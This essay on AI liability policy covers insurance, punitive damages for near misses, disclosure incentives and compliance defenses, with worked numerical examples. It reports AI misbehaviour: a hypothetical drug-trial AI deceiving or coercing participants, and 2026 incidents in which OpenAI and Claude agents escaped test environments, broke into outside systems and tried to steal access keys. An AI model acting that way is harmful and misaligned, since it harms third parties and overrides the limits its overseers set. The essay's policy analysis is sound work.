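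Insurers also struggled to tell which customers were secure. They relied on questionnaires that missed important details, and customers resisted closer inspection. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers also often didn't know which safeguards to demand. Shavell's model predicts that insurance will make companies less careful under these conditions.

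Worse, insurers sometimes reduced their customers' liability without reducing the danger. After an attack, insurers brought in lawyers, who might discourage investigators from recording what had gone wrong in case a victim used the record in court. Insurers therefore lost some of the evidence they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. Insurers could test AI models more directly, by paying experts to attack them. Trout also argues that stronger disclosure rules and strict liability would leave less for lawyers to hide.

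Trout's second reply is that crude premiums can still help. Premiums that rise with a developer's size and number of users discourage it from expanding too fast, even if they don't reward care. As evidence that insurers can set such prices, Trout notes that cyber insurance has usually been profitable. In 2017, the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. Trout blames cyber insurers' later losses on the pandemic, which sent employees home to less secure computers.

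But insurers can profit by charging enough on average, even if their customers don't become safer. Crude premiums could in principle slow developers down, but a bill of $160 million a year would hardly deter a developer with $200 billion. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger argument about prices. Trout's best answer is that a specialist insurer wouldn't have to compete for customers by asking fewer questions.

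Other critics worry that relying on private insurers would leave governments without their own expertise. Trout accepts the concern but thinks insurers can also help regulators, for example by testing a standard that the government later makes compulsory, as happened with airbags. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that, in the case of cyber insurance, the United States could have required companies to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier than it did if officials hadn't assumed insurers would collect the data. A government that makes developers buy insurance should therefore require them to report incidents from the start.

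### What insurers would cover in 2026

Developers already have several kinds of insurance that might pay for ordinary AI failures, including coverage for professional mistakes, such as faulty software, and for injuries and property damage. Few of these policies mention AI. Trout found that brokers expected them to cover most harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots, but that this could change quickly. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in late 2025.

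Trout reported that by January 2026 some major insurers had begun to exclude AI risks, while start-ups including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch were competing to help fill the gap. These products mainly reassure businesses that an AI system they buy will work. Large developers have found it harder to get enough cover. Insurers were reluctant to cover the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic, even though those lawsuits concerned harms far smaller than a catastrophe.

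Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Standard policies almost always exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one claim. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* takes a hopeful view of insurers' retreat, because nervous cyber insurers helped make better security standard practice. But those insurers had this effect because companies could get cover by improving their security. An insurer that excludes a risk gives its customers no such reason to reduce it.

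### Punitive damages for near misses

*Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Weil's article in Noema, begins with an AI system that kills a million people. Because any ordinary award for such a disaster would exhaust both the developer's money and its insurance, Weil would have courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become ill. The developer can afford to compensate them. But it has also learned that its system will harm people to reach a goal, and it couldn't have been sure that the harm would be this limited. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would also pay damages for the larger disaster it risked.

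Suppose the developer in the opening example has a 5% chance per year of a near miss like this one, which does $10 million of harm. The developer also creates $800 million a year of expected harm from the disaster that it doesn't pay for. To cover that amount, a court should award punitive damages of $800 million divided by 5%, or $16 billion, for each near miss. Suppose also that a safeguard costs $300 million a year and halves the chance of both events. Under ordinary liability for the disaster, the safeguard would save the developer only $100 million a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Punitive damages would raise the saving to $500 million, which is enough to justify buying the safeguard.

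In general, if a disaster has probability *u* and does harm *H*, a near miss has probability *w*, and the developer can pay at most *y*, the award for a near miss should be *u(H − y)/w*. The developer must also be able to pay that award. In this example, near misses have to be at least about four times as likely as the disaster, or the award would exceed the $200 billion the developer can pay. For a $10 trillion disaster, they would have to be about 49 times as likely.

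The formula assumes that whatever prevents near misses also prevents disasters. If the developer found a way to stop only the near misses, it could save $800 million a year without making a disaster any less likely. Weil proposes concentrating punitive damages on cases where fixing the cause would most reduce the risk of disaster. Courts would need good technical evidence to identify these cases, as well as an estimate of the chance of disaster. Juries could hardly produce that estimate on their own, but courts could take it from an approved risk level.

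American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil would have to persuade them or legislatures to drop that condition. The Constitution is a greater obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be acceptable. In the drug trial, the award would have to be 1,600 times the compensation. The table compares what the developer would expect to pay for the disaster risk under each policy, assuming that insurers charge a fair price.

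| Policy | Expected payments per year, out of $1 billion of harm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $200 million |
| Liability and a rule requiring $200 billion in assets | $200 million |
| Liability and $2 billion of insurance | $202 million |
| Liability and punitive damages of nine times compensation | $204.5 million |
| Liability and $20 billion of insurance | $220 million |
| Liability and unlimited punitive damages | $1 billion |

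The Court has sometimes considered potential harm as well as actual harm. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a $10 million award although the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court explained that only potential harm to the person suing counts. A patient in the drug trial could point to the risk of their own death, but not to the risk of millions of other deaths.

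Weil wants legislatures to establish this liability in advance. That would help with one of the Court's concerns, that defendants should have fair warning of penalties. It wouldn't obviously remove the limit on punishing a defendant for harm to people who aren't in court. A legislature might do better to make developers pay the extra amount to the government as a tax on near misses, which would be a form of regulation.

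Some dangers might also arrive without any near misses. A model could behave well until it was capable enough to do enormous harm, and the first sign of an engineered pandemic could be the pandemic. Weil replies that the threat of punitive damages can influence developers before any near miss happens, as long as they expect that one is likely enough. This is a good reply for unreliable agents, which will probably fail in small ways first. It doesn't help when the developer expects no smaller failures, and Weil accepts that other policies are needed there.

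### Harms that remain without a price

Even if a government used all of these policies, developers would pay little for a disaster that had no related near misses and whose damage exceeded their assets and insurance. They would also pay nothing for a disaster that left no courts to hear claims. Insurers couldn't pay for a disaster on that scale either, and their owners would have no more to lose than the developers' owners.

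Developers would also not have to pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular developer, because there would be no award for an insurer to cover or a court to multiply. Trout gives the slow decline of local newspapers as an example of a harm too diffuse for lawsuits.

Developers would still do too little safety research. Weil grants in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone doesn't solve this problem. A mutual insurer could pay for some research, but Trout expects an insurer to support only work that makes its customers' existing products safer, not speculative new ways of building AI.

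Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no private insurer can cover, and spend the money on safety. In the opening example, a developer with $20 billion of insurance would pay about $780 million a year. The government could collect the charge without waiting for a lawsuit, but it would have to estimate the risk itself and reduce the charge when a developer made its model safer. A regulator that could do this well would also know enough to set a good approved risk level, so the charge would be most useful for rewarding safety improvements that the regulator hadn't thought to require.

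## What developers find out and disclose

To approve a sensible level of risk, a government has to know how dangerous a model is, and the developer's employees are the people most likely to know. But if a developer warns a regulator about a danger in a memo, a victim could later use that memo to help prove that the developer knew about it. Liability can therefore undermine regulation if it makes developers reluctant to look for risks or report them.

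Plaintiffs already use developers' warnings against them. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order, not damages, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a roughly 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses, then write that the developers "are not wrong".

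### Why liability discourages looking

Ramakrishnan argues that a company selling any dangerous product has a commercial reason not to test it, since it might find something that would scare customers. Lawsuits can strengthen that reason, because test records may help victims prove that the product caused their injuries. The records may also prove that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. The company can present its testing as evidence of care, but a jury may not agree.

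Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. For $1 million, the developer could investigate the danger and halve that chance, which would reduce expected harm by $5 million. Suppose also that victims would win in court 20% of the time without the investigation's records and 60% of the time with them. If the developer doesn't investigate, it expects to pay $2 million in damages. If it does, it expects to pay $3 million in damages plus $1 million for the investigation, so it is $2 million better off not investigating. Without liability, it would be only $1 million better off not investigating.

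In general, an investigation reduces expected damages only if it lowers the risk by a larger factor than it raises the victims' chance of winning. If the probability of harm falls from *p₀* to *p₁* and the victims' chance of winning rises from *q₀* to *q₁*, the condition is *p₀/p₁ > q₁/q₀*. In the example, the risk falls by half but the victims' chance triples. If the developer could have removed the danger completely, it would have saved $2 million in damages and the investigation would have been worth its cost. So liability encourages developers to look for problems they can fix, but can discourage them from looking for problems they can only reduce, and nobody yet knows how to remove many of the worst AI risks.

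A developer has even less reason to investigate harm that has already happened. Searching old records can't undo the harm, and though it might help prevent another accident, it might also help victims identify whom to sue.

### How the liability rule changes the problem

Under negligence, a developer may not want a record of the dangers it knew about and the precautions it rejected. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested that strict liability might help, because victims wouldn't need that record to win. In 2026, Ramakrishnan called it at most a partial solution. Evidence of carelessness would still make punitive damages possible and encourage juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of damages, but then developers might pay too little to make them careful.

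Strict liability also makes it more costly for a developer to have evidence that its model caused harm. Suppose certain records would raise the victims' chance of proving causation from 20% to 60%. Under strict liability, the records would raise the developer's chance of having to pay by 40 percentage points. If victims must also prove negligence, and would succeed half the time, the records would raise that chance by only 20 points.

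Ramakrishnan considers a developer deciding how to release a model. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do, and the victims of a cyberattack may be able to trace it to the model. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run it privately. This makes misuse more likely and harder to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence is better here because a court can hold the riskier release against the developer. But this helps only if victims can show that the attacker used that model, which publishing the weights makes difficult.

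### Why this matters more for AI

Regulators can order the makers of cars and chemicals to test their products or report dangers. Frontier developers face weaker requirements, though some states have begun to demand safety reports. Governments also depend heavily on what those developers choose to study. Some of the most serious risks, such as a model escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon, are among the least understood. Ramakrishnan thinks that learning more about such risks may be the most urgent task in governing frontier AI, and finds it disturbing that tort law can hinder it.

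An approved risk level could be misleading if developers avoid looking for dangers. A developer that has never looked for a danger can honestly tell a regulator that it has no evidence of exceeding the limit. Abolishing liability wouldn't entirely solve this, because a regulator's power to block a profitable release also gives developers a reason not to look for problems.

### What lawsuits can bring to light

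Lawsuits can also expose what companies already know. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira (2022), whose argument Ramakrishnan discusses, favor negligence liability for this reason. To prove carelessness, victims have to investigate how a company weighed risks and which precautions it rejected. What they find can damage the company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Victims have less reason to investigate if they can win without proving fault. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawyers have helped start car recalls, and studies in which the risk to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it stood to lose.

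*Raine v. OpenAI*, the suicide case described earlier, shows what kind of conduct a lawsuit might reveal. The family alleges that Sam Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by one day, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI denies that it was careless, and no court has found the allegations true. They come from the initial complaint, which plaintiffs usually file before they get access to a company's internal documents. The case so far is therefore better evidence of what victims' lawyers look for than of what courts can uncover.

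Ramakrishnan accepts that Jacob and Shapira's argument has force, but doesn't think it justifies making every victim prove carelessness. It would be unfair to make a family with a strong case pay for an investigation for the public's benefit. Families have a reason to investigate anyway, since proof of outrageous conduct can increase what a jury awards. Several other complaints against OpenAI make allegations like the Raines', which supports this point.

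A greater weakness is that lawsuits can uncover only what people at the company wrote down or remember. If developers respond to the threat of lawsuits by investigating less, there will be less to find. Most cases also settle before judgment, and a settlement may end the search for evidence. Anything a lawsuit revealed after a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

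On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. It published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

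A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would probably have kept quiet about the incidents. Anthropic even listed precautions that could have prevented them, such as checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the tests as they ran, and such a list would help a lawyer trying to prove negligence. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and revised its account of the first three. It had originally described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After further study, it concluded that the models had been biased in how they interpreted evidence that their targets were real, and had acted recklessly.

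Another incident came to light without the developer's help. In May, attackers flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some containing malicious code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) describes how outside researchers linked the attack to OpenAI's agents in September. According to the researchers, OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, so an early warning might have helped. OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026).

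The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the European Union's AI Office but not the RubyGems attack. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. It isn't clear that EU law required these reports, because its definition of a serious incident fits cyberattacks poorly.

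Willison sees two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. Either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its own records, or it knew about the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. Fear of liability could have contributed to either, but so could poor monitoring or embarrassment.

OpenAI's openness about the Hugging Face hack didn't protect it from being sued. A public interest law group filed suit two months after the disclosure (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*).

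California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing at least eighty incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI withheld the full set of incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, it fits both arguments, because OpenAI held back information when it faced legal trouble and the state is using the law to try to get it.

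These cases can't show how much liability affects disclosure. We know only about incidents that somebody disclosed or discovered, and we can't compare these developers with similar ones that victims couldn't sue. Anthropic also had other reasons to disclose. OpenAI had just done so, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, when hiding the incidents from investors would have carried its own legal risk. The known damage was small for a company of its size. Anthropic's conduct is good evidence that the threat of lawsuits doesn't always stop developers from disclosing incidents, but a developer might act differently if it found that its model had helped cause a $100 billion disaster.

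We can learn more from the cases about the value of outsiders. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January. Its staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Also in August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate Claude incident from its own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

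### Making it costly not to look

Independent evaluators need access that a developer can't withdraw. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information and covers records from outside the period of the incidents. But it initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. A legal right of access would matter more at a less willing developer.

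Governments can also make testing and reporting compulsory, so that developers cannot legally choose to remain ignorant, but a developer might still test halfheartedly. LawAI points out that when a law requires only summaries of whatever assessments a developer chooses to do, the developer can limit what the government learns by assessing less. It recommends requiring developers to report observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, even if no harm results. It would also require them to maintain reasonable ways of detecting such events, to discourage willful blindness.

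Another approach is to make honesty less risky. LawAI suggests a safe harbor like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. A law could also keep the report out of court while letting victims sue. In the earlier example, if the victims' chance of winning stayed at 20%, the developer would expect to pay $1 million in damages after investigating. Even with the $1 million cost of the investigation, it would be no worse off than if it hadn't looked. But victims would lose useful evidence, and the public might never see it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a milder change, in which legislatures would require developers to investigate and document risks, and courts would treat this work as evidence of care.

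Ramakrishnan proposes several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that lost a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or only if it hadn't taken reasonable steps to do so. The first rule would be harder to evade, but it would punish a developer that searched in good faith and missed something, as Anthropic did at first. A developer could also owe extra damages for failing to hire competent, independent investigators, and after a catastrophe its directors and officers could be personally liable for that failure. Similar penalties could apply if the developer didn't use a safeguard that a comparable developer used, which would give companies a reason to study each other's safety work.

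In the earlier example, damages for a developer that hadn't investigated would have to more than double before investigating became cheaper. If victims had only a 5% chance of winning without the records, damages would have to rise more than eightfold, to over $8 billion. So the penalty has to be larger the more ignorance protects the developer. Personal liability for the people in charge would still have an effect even when ordinary damages would already bankrupt the developer.

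Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes to liability would be enough, which is one reason the 2026 article calls for regulation. Ramakrishnan had put more emphasis on liability in a September 2024 article for the Wall Street Journal. *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI* argued for building on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature while people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. The change is smaller than that title suggests, since only four months before it was published, Ramakrishnan had co-written the article with van der Merwe and Anderljung that preferred regulation.

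In 2024, Ramakrishnan saw the limited understanding of AI safety as a reason to wait before regulating. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought that highly dangerous abilities were emerging while this understanding was still at an early stage. Ramakrishnan now saw the lack of understanding as a reason to regulate, having concluded that liability could discourage the safety research needed to improve it.

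## Whether meeting an approved risk level should protect a developer in court

A model that meets an approved risk level can still cause a disaster, because the approved risk is rarely zero. Victims could then argue that the developer should have done more, and the developer could answer that the government had accepted the risk. Lawyers call this answer a compliance defense when the law recognizes it.

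A legislature's main choices are to make approval irrelevant in court, let the developer use it as evidence of care, or let it bar victims' claims altogether. People often call a complete bar a safe harbor or a shield.

### How courts treat compliance now

American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company was careful, but not as proof. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci explain that in most states, breaking a safety rule without a good excuse proves negligence if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a rule requires 40 units of care, a company that takes 39 is negligent, but a company that takes 40 may still lose if the court thinks it should have taken 50. The law is similar in France, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands. In Germany and Portugal, breaking a rule creates only a presumption of fault, which the company can rebut.

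Legal textbooks often say that courts treat violations of safety rules as negligence out of respect for elected bodies. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out that the same respect should stop courts from demanding more than those bodies did. The usual reply, that legislators meant to set only a minimum, doesn't explain why they would choose a minimum instead of the right amount of care. Geistfeld writes in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014) that many scholars consider this area of law a muddle.

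Schwartz (2000), in *Statutory Interpretation, Capture, and Tort Law*, argues that when a federal safety law is unclear about whether compliance bars a tort claim, courts should hold that it does, partly because Congress could correct that reading more easily than the opposite one. This argument is about interpreting unclear laws, but a legislature writing a new AI law can specify the legal effect of approval, so it needs to know how each possible rule would affect safety.

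### What each rule does to the next safeguard

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% chance of disaster. Advanced measures cost $50 million and leave a 0.5% chance, and comprehensive measures cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% chance. As shown earlier, the comprehensive measures are best for society, but strict liability leads this developer to buy only the basic ones. The calculations that follow use Ramakrishnan's figures but don't come from the article.

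Now suppose the government approves any model with no more than a 0.5% chance of this disaster, so the developer has to buy the advanced measures. The comprehensive ones would cost another $150 million and reduce expected harm by $800 million, for a net gain to society of $650 million.

If approval is no defense and liability is strict, the developer will buy the $150 million safeguards only if they save it more than that in expected damages. The safeguards reduce the chance of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, so the victims' chance of winning, multiplied by the amount the developer can pay, has to exceed $37.5 billion ($150 million divided by 0.4%). A developer with $5 billion would save at most $20 million and wouldn't buy them. A developer with $200 billion would buy them if victims had at least about a 19% chance of winning.

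Under negligence, the threshold is the $30 billion calculated earlier, if a court would certainly require the comprehensive measures and accept them as enough.

Treating approval as evidence of care could make a large difference under negligence, but it makes little under strict liability, where care isn't the issue. Suppose approval persuades juries 70% of the time that the advanced measures were enough. The developer then expects to lose only 30% of negligence cases, and the threshold rises from $30 billion to $100 billion. If victims had less than a 15% chance of proving carelessness, the threshold would exceed the $200 billion of harm, and no developer would buy the comprehensive measures, however rich it was. A jury might well be that reluctant to call a developer careless after hearing that government experts had examined the model and accepted the risk. So approval that counts only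 as evidence could protect a developer almost as well as a legal shield.

If meeting an approved risk level bars claims for damages, the comprehensive measures save the developer nothing in damages, however wealthy it is. The developer might still buy them to protect its reputation or share price.

A shield would therefore reduce safety mainly at developers rich enough for liability to influence them. It wouldn't make the developer with $5 billion any less careful about this disaster, since liability wouldn't have made it buy the comprehensive measures, but it would deprive victims of up to $5 billion in compensation.

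### When courts punish careful companies by mistake

The main economic argument for protecting compliant companies is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, model companies that decide whether to release a product and whether to take a precaution. Only some products need the precaution. A court can tell whether a company took it, but sometimes misjudges whether the product needed it. In the model, companies receive only part of the benefit their products bring to society, and the government can't make up the difference with subsidies.

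An example with invented numbers shows how courts' mistakes can discourage useful products. Suppose a product is worth $60 million to society and an accident would do $1 billion of harm. The chance of an accident is 2% if the product is safe and 5% if it is dangerous, but a $20 million precaution would reduce the dangerous product's risk to 1%. Suppose also that courts misjudge products a third of the time.

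Damages have to be $600 million to make companies with dangerous products take the precaution, because skipping it then costs them $20 million on average. A company with a safe product is right to skip the precaution, but it still expects to pay $4 million because courts make mistakes. If the product would earn less than that, the company won't release it. Society then loses the product's $60 million of benefits and avoids only $20 million of expected harm.

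A regulator can help by examining products in advance and clearing those that seem safe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that the right amount of protection from liability depends on what happens when the regulator clears a dangerous product by mistake. In the example, that product is worth $60 million and does $50 million of expected harm without the precaution. Society is still better off with it, so clearance should bar liability.

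If the product were worth only $40 million, society would be better off without it unless its maker took the precaution. Clearance should then reduce damages but not eliminate them. For instance, if every company would earn at least $1 million from its product, damages of $150 million wouldn't drive any safe product off the market. A company with a wrongly cleared product would expect to pay $5 million. That wouldn't be enough to make the company take the precaution, but it would keep the least profitable of these products off the market.

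The regulator also has to be accurate. Suppose companies' earnings from the $60 million product are equally likely to fall anywhere from $1 million to $60 million. By the model's formulas, barring liability is then worthwhile only if at least about 84% of the products the regulator clears are safe.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer note a drawback to announcing the regulator's finding in advance. If the regulator wrongly clears a dangerous product, the company learns that it can skip the precaution, whereas it would have to worry about the finding if it came out only at trial. The benefit of announcing early is that courts can use lower damages, which encourages companies to release more safe products.

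Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection in court might be justified for vaccines and drugs, but not for aircraft maintenance. In the published version of their paper (2013), they add cars to the cases where it isn't justified.

### Whether this argument applies to frontier AI

Many frontier models would probably pass the first test. With the advanced measures, the model in Ramakrishnan's example does $1 billion of expected harm, and a leading model could easily be worth more than that to society. But the test depends on the regulator usually being right about which products need further precautions. In the example, the approved level is too lax for every developer that could do $200 billion of harm, so every model the regulator clears needs more safeguards.

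Schwartzstein and Shleifer also leave out companies that can't pay for the harm they do. A developer that has $5 billion and takes the advanced measures expects to pay at most $25 million for the disaster, which would hardly stop it from releasing a model that might earn billions. A developer with $200 billion could expect to pay up to $1 billion, which might stop it. So fear of lawsuits is most likely to prevent useful releases by the same developers it would push to be safer.

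The argument for protection is stronger for everyday harms. People constantly ask models for help with medicine, law and code, and a developer could face thousands of claims over answers that were reasonable at the time. In these cases the developer can pay damages, courts will sometimes be wrong, and most of the benefit of a good answer goes to the user. But judges could also address this by dismissing weak claims early, as Ramakrishnan suggests, without protecting careless developers.

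Schwartzstein and Shleifer give another reason to encourage business activity. When a company hires someone who would otherwise receive unemployment benefits, taxpayers save money, but the company gets none of the savings. This reason may not apply to AI, which could have the opposite effect if it replaces workers.

### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system that developers could choose to join, in which a government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that met one organization's standards would be immune from tort claims when other people misused its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity wouldn't cover a developer's own use of a model, so victims could still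 sue over an incident like the one in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company, because the law deals with such crimes in other ways. Ball also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would write the first AI safety standards, based on whichever cases reached them, and that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Lawsuits are also expensive. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the American program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

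The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company can do little to stop fraud without listening to its customers' calls, while an AI developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how people use it. Ball says only the developer can take primary responsibility for some tasks, including making the model resistant to manipulation and monitoring for illegal requests. A liability shield would leave certifiers to decide how much of this work is enough.

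In Ramakrishnan's numerical example, a voluntary shield could either improve safety or reduce it. Suppose the disaster would result from misuse, there is no other regulation, liability is strict, and victims always win in court. Certification requires the advanced measures.

| Developer's assets | Choice without certification | Its total cost | Its total cost if certified | Change in expected harm |
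|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic measures | $60 million | $50 million | Falls from $2 billion to $1 billion |
| $100 billion | Comprehensive measures | $300 million | $50 million | Rises from $200 million to $1 billion |

Both developers would choose certification. The poorer one would become safer, because the shield is worth more to it than the extra precautions cost, but the richer one would stop buying the comprehensive measures. If certifiers required those measures, the richer developer would still seek certification, since $200 million is less than $300 million, but the poorer one would stay out and keep its basic measures.

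Certifiers could solve this problem by requiring more of richer developers. Ball expects certifiers to specialize in different kinds of companies, which might make this possible. But certifiers would compete for customers, and a rich developer would prefer one that required less.

Ball's proposal guards against lax certifiers mainly by letting the government revoke their licenses. Every developer that a certifier had approved would then lose its protection in court, including those whose models had done no harm. This gives developers a reason to avoid a certifier that is likely to lose its license, but less reason to exceed a respected standard that is slightly out of date. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a single certifier could also cover most of the industry, and the government might hesitate to revoke its license.

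Ball also offers weaker versions of the shield. One would apply only to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above it, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption that it had been careful, which victims could try to disprove. If the shield disappeared above the threshold, the developer with $100 billion would again have a reason to buy the comprehensive measures, while everyday claims would no longer discourage useful models. But developers would lose the incentive to prevent smaller harms, which liability is best at preventing because developers can afford to pay for them.

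In an earlier Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball wrote that liability alone does little to make companies prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme costs. If so, keeping liability above the threshold would achieve less than the arithmetic suggests, and the certifiers' standards would matter more.

Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, oppose broad shields. They note that developers can already use compliance as evidence of reasonable care. They argue that granting a shield in return for transparency and outside verification alone would be historically unusual and would greatly reduce developers' incentive to take precautions that no rule required. Ball's certifiers would demand more than transparency, so this objection is weaker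 against his plan. But Weil and Arnold also stress that nobody yet knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. Under those conditions, even a demanding standard will probably leave out something important. California's SB 813 already proposed a shield for developers that met third-party standards, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

### Why courts might demand more than regulators

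De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give a reason for courts to be stricter than regulators. A regulator's minimum standard can rule out the cheapest ways of being careless, and a company may then find it cheaper to meet the court's stricter standard than to remain liable. If meeting the minimum protected the company in court, it would lose this incentive to take more care.

Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer could also spend $120 million in total on measures that leave a 0.3% chance of disaster. The developer has $28 billion, courts require the comprehensive measures, and victims always sue. Without regulation, the developer would choose the advanced measures, which would cost it $190 million including expected damages, over the comprehensive ones, which would cost $200 million. If the government then approved nothing riskier than 0.3%, the new option would meet the limit but cost $204 million including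 expected damages, so the developer would choose the comprehensive measures. If meeting the limit also shielded it from liability, the developer would spend only $120 million on the new option, and expected harm would be $600 million instead of $200 million.

In this example, the minimum has this effect only on developers that have about $27 billion to $30 billion. Richer developers would satisfy the court anyway, and poorer ones would do only what the regulator required. The argument therefore applies better to smaller harms, for which more developers have enough to lose.

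De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci limit their conclusion to rules that set a minimum. They accept that a complete defense may make sense for other kinds of regulation, and cite Peter Huber and Kip Viscusi, who favor immunity because they assume regulators are better at deciding how much risk society should accept. They also suggest that courts may have expanded liability too far because legal doctrine doesn't distinguish clearly enough between these kinds of regulation.

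If the government approved only a 0.1% chance of disaster, it could bar claims against developers who met that limit without losing any of the safeguards in Ramakrishnan's example. But a developer protected from claims would have little reason to adopt better safeguards invented later. A law could reduce this problem by making each approval expire after a short time, or by withdrawing protection when a developer learned of a danger that the regulator hadn't considered. If a limit is only a minimum standard, the law should say so, because juries might otherwise conclude from the approval that the developer had done enough.

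### Removing liability after setting a lenient limit

A liability shield is especially dangerous if the government adds it after setting the safety standard. In Shavell's model, a regulator should usually set a lower standard when companies also face liability, because liability makes the most dangerous companies take more care than the standard requires. If a legislature later bars lawsuits without raising the standard, nothing makes those companies exceed it.

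Suppose half of all models could cause $200 billion of harm and the other half only $20 billion. Each developer knows which kind it has, but the regulator doesn't. The safety measures cost the same and are equally effective for both kinds. The comprehensive measures are best for the more dangerous models, while the advanced ones are best for the others. Every developer can pay up to $50 billion, liability is strict and victims always win. The table shows the cost of precautions plus expected harm for each kind of model.

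| Policy | More dangerous model | Less dangerous model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% limit with liability | $400 million | $150 million | $275 million |
| 0.1% limit without liability | $400 million | $220 million | $310 million |
| 0.5% limit without liability | $1.05 billion | $150 million | $600 million |

When developers are liable, each chooses the right measures, and the 0.5% limit is needed only in case some developer is too poor for lawsuits to deter it. Without liability, the regulator should tighten the limit to 0.1%, even though this makes developers of the less dangerous models spend too much. Barring lawsuits while leaving the limit at 0.5% raises the average cost by $325 million, and tightening the limit would avoid $290 million of that increase.

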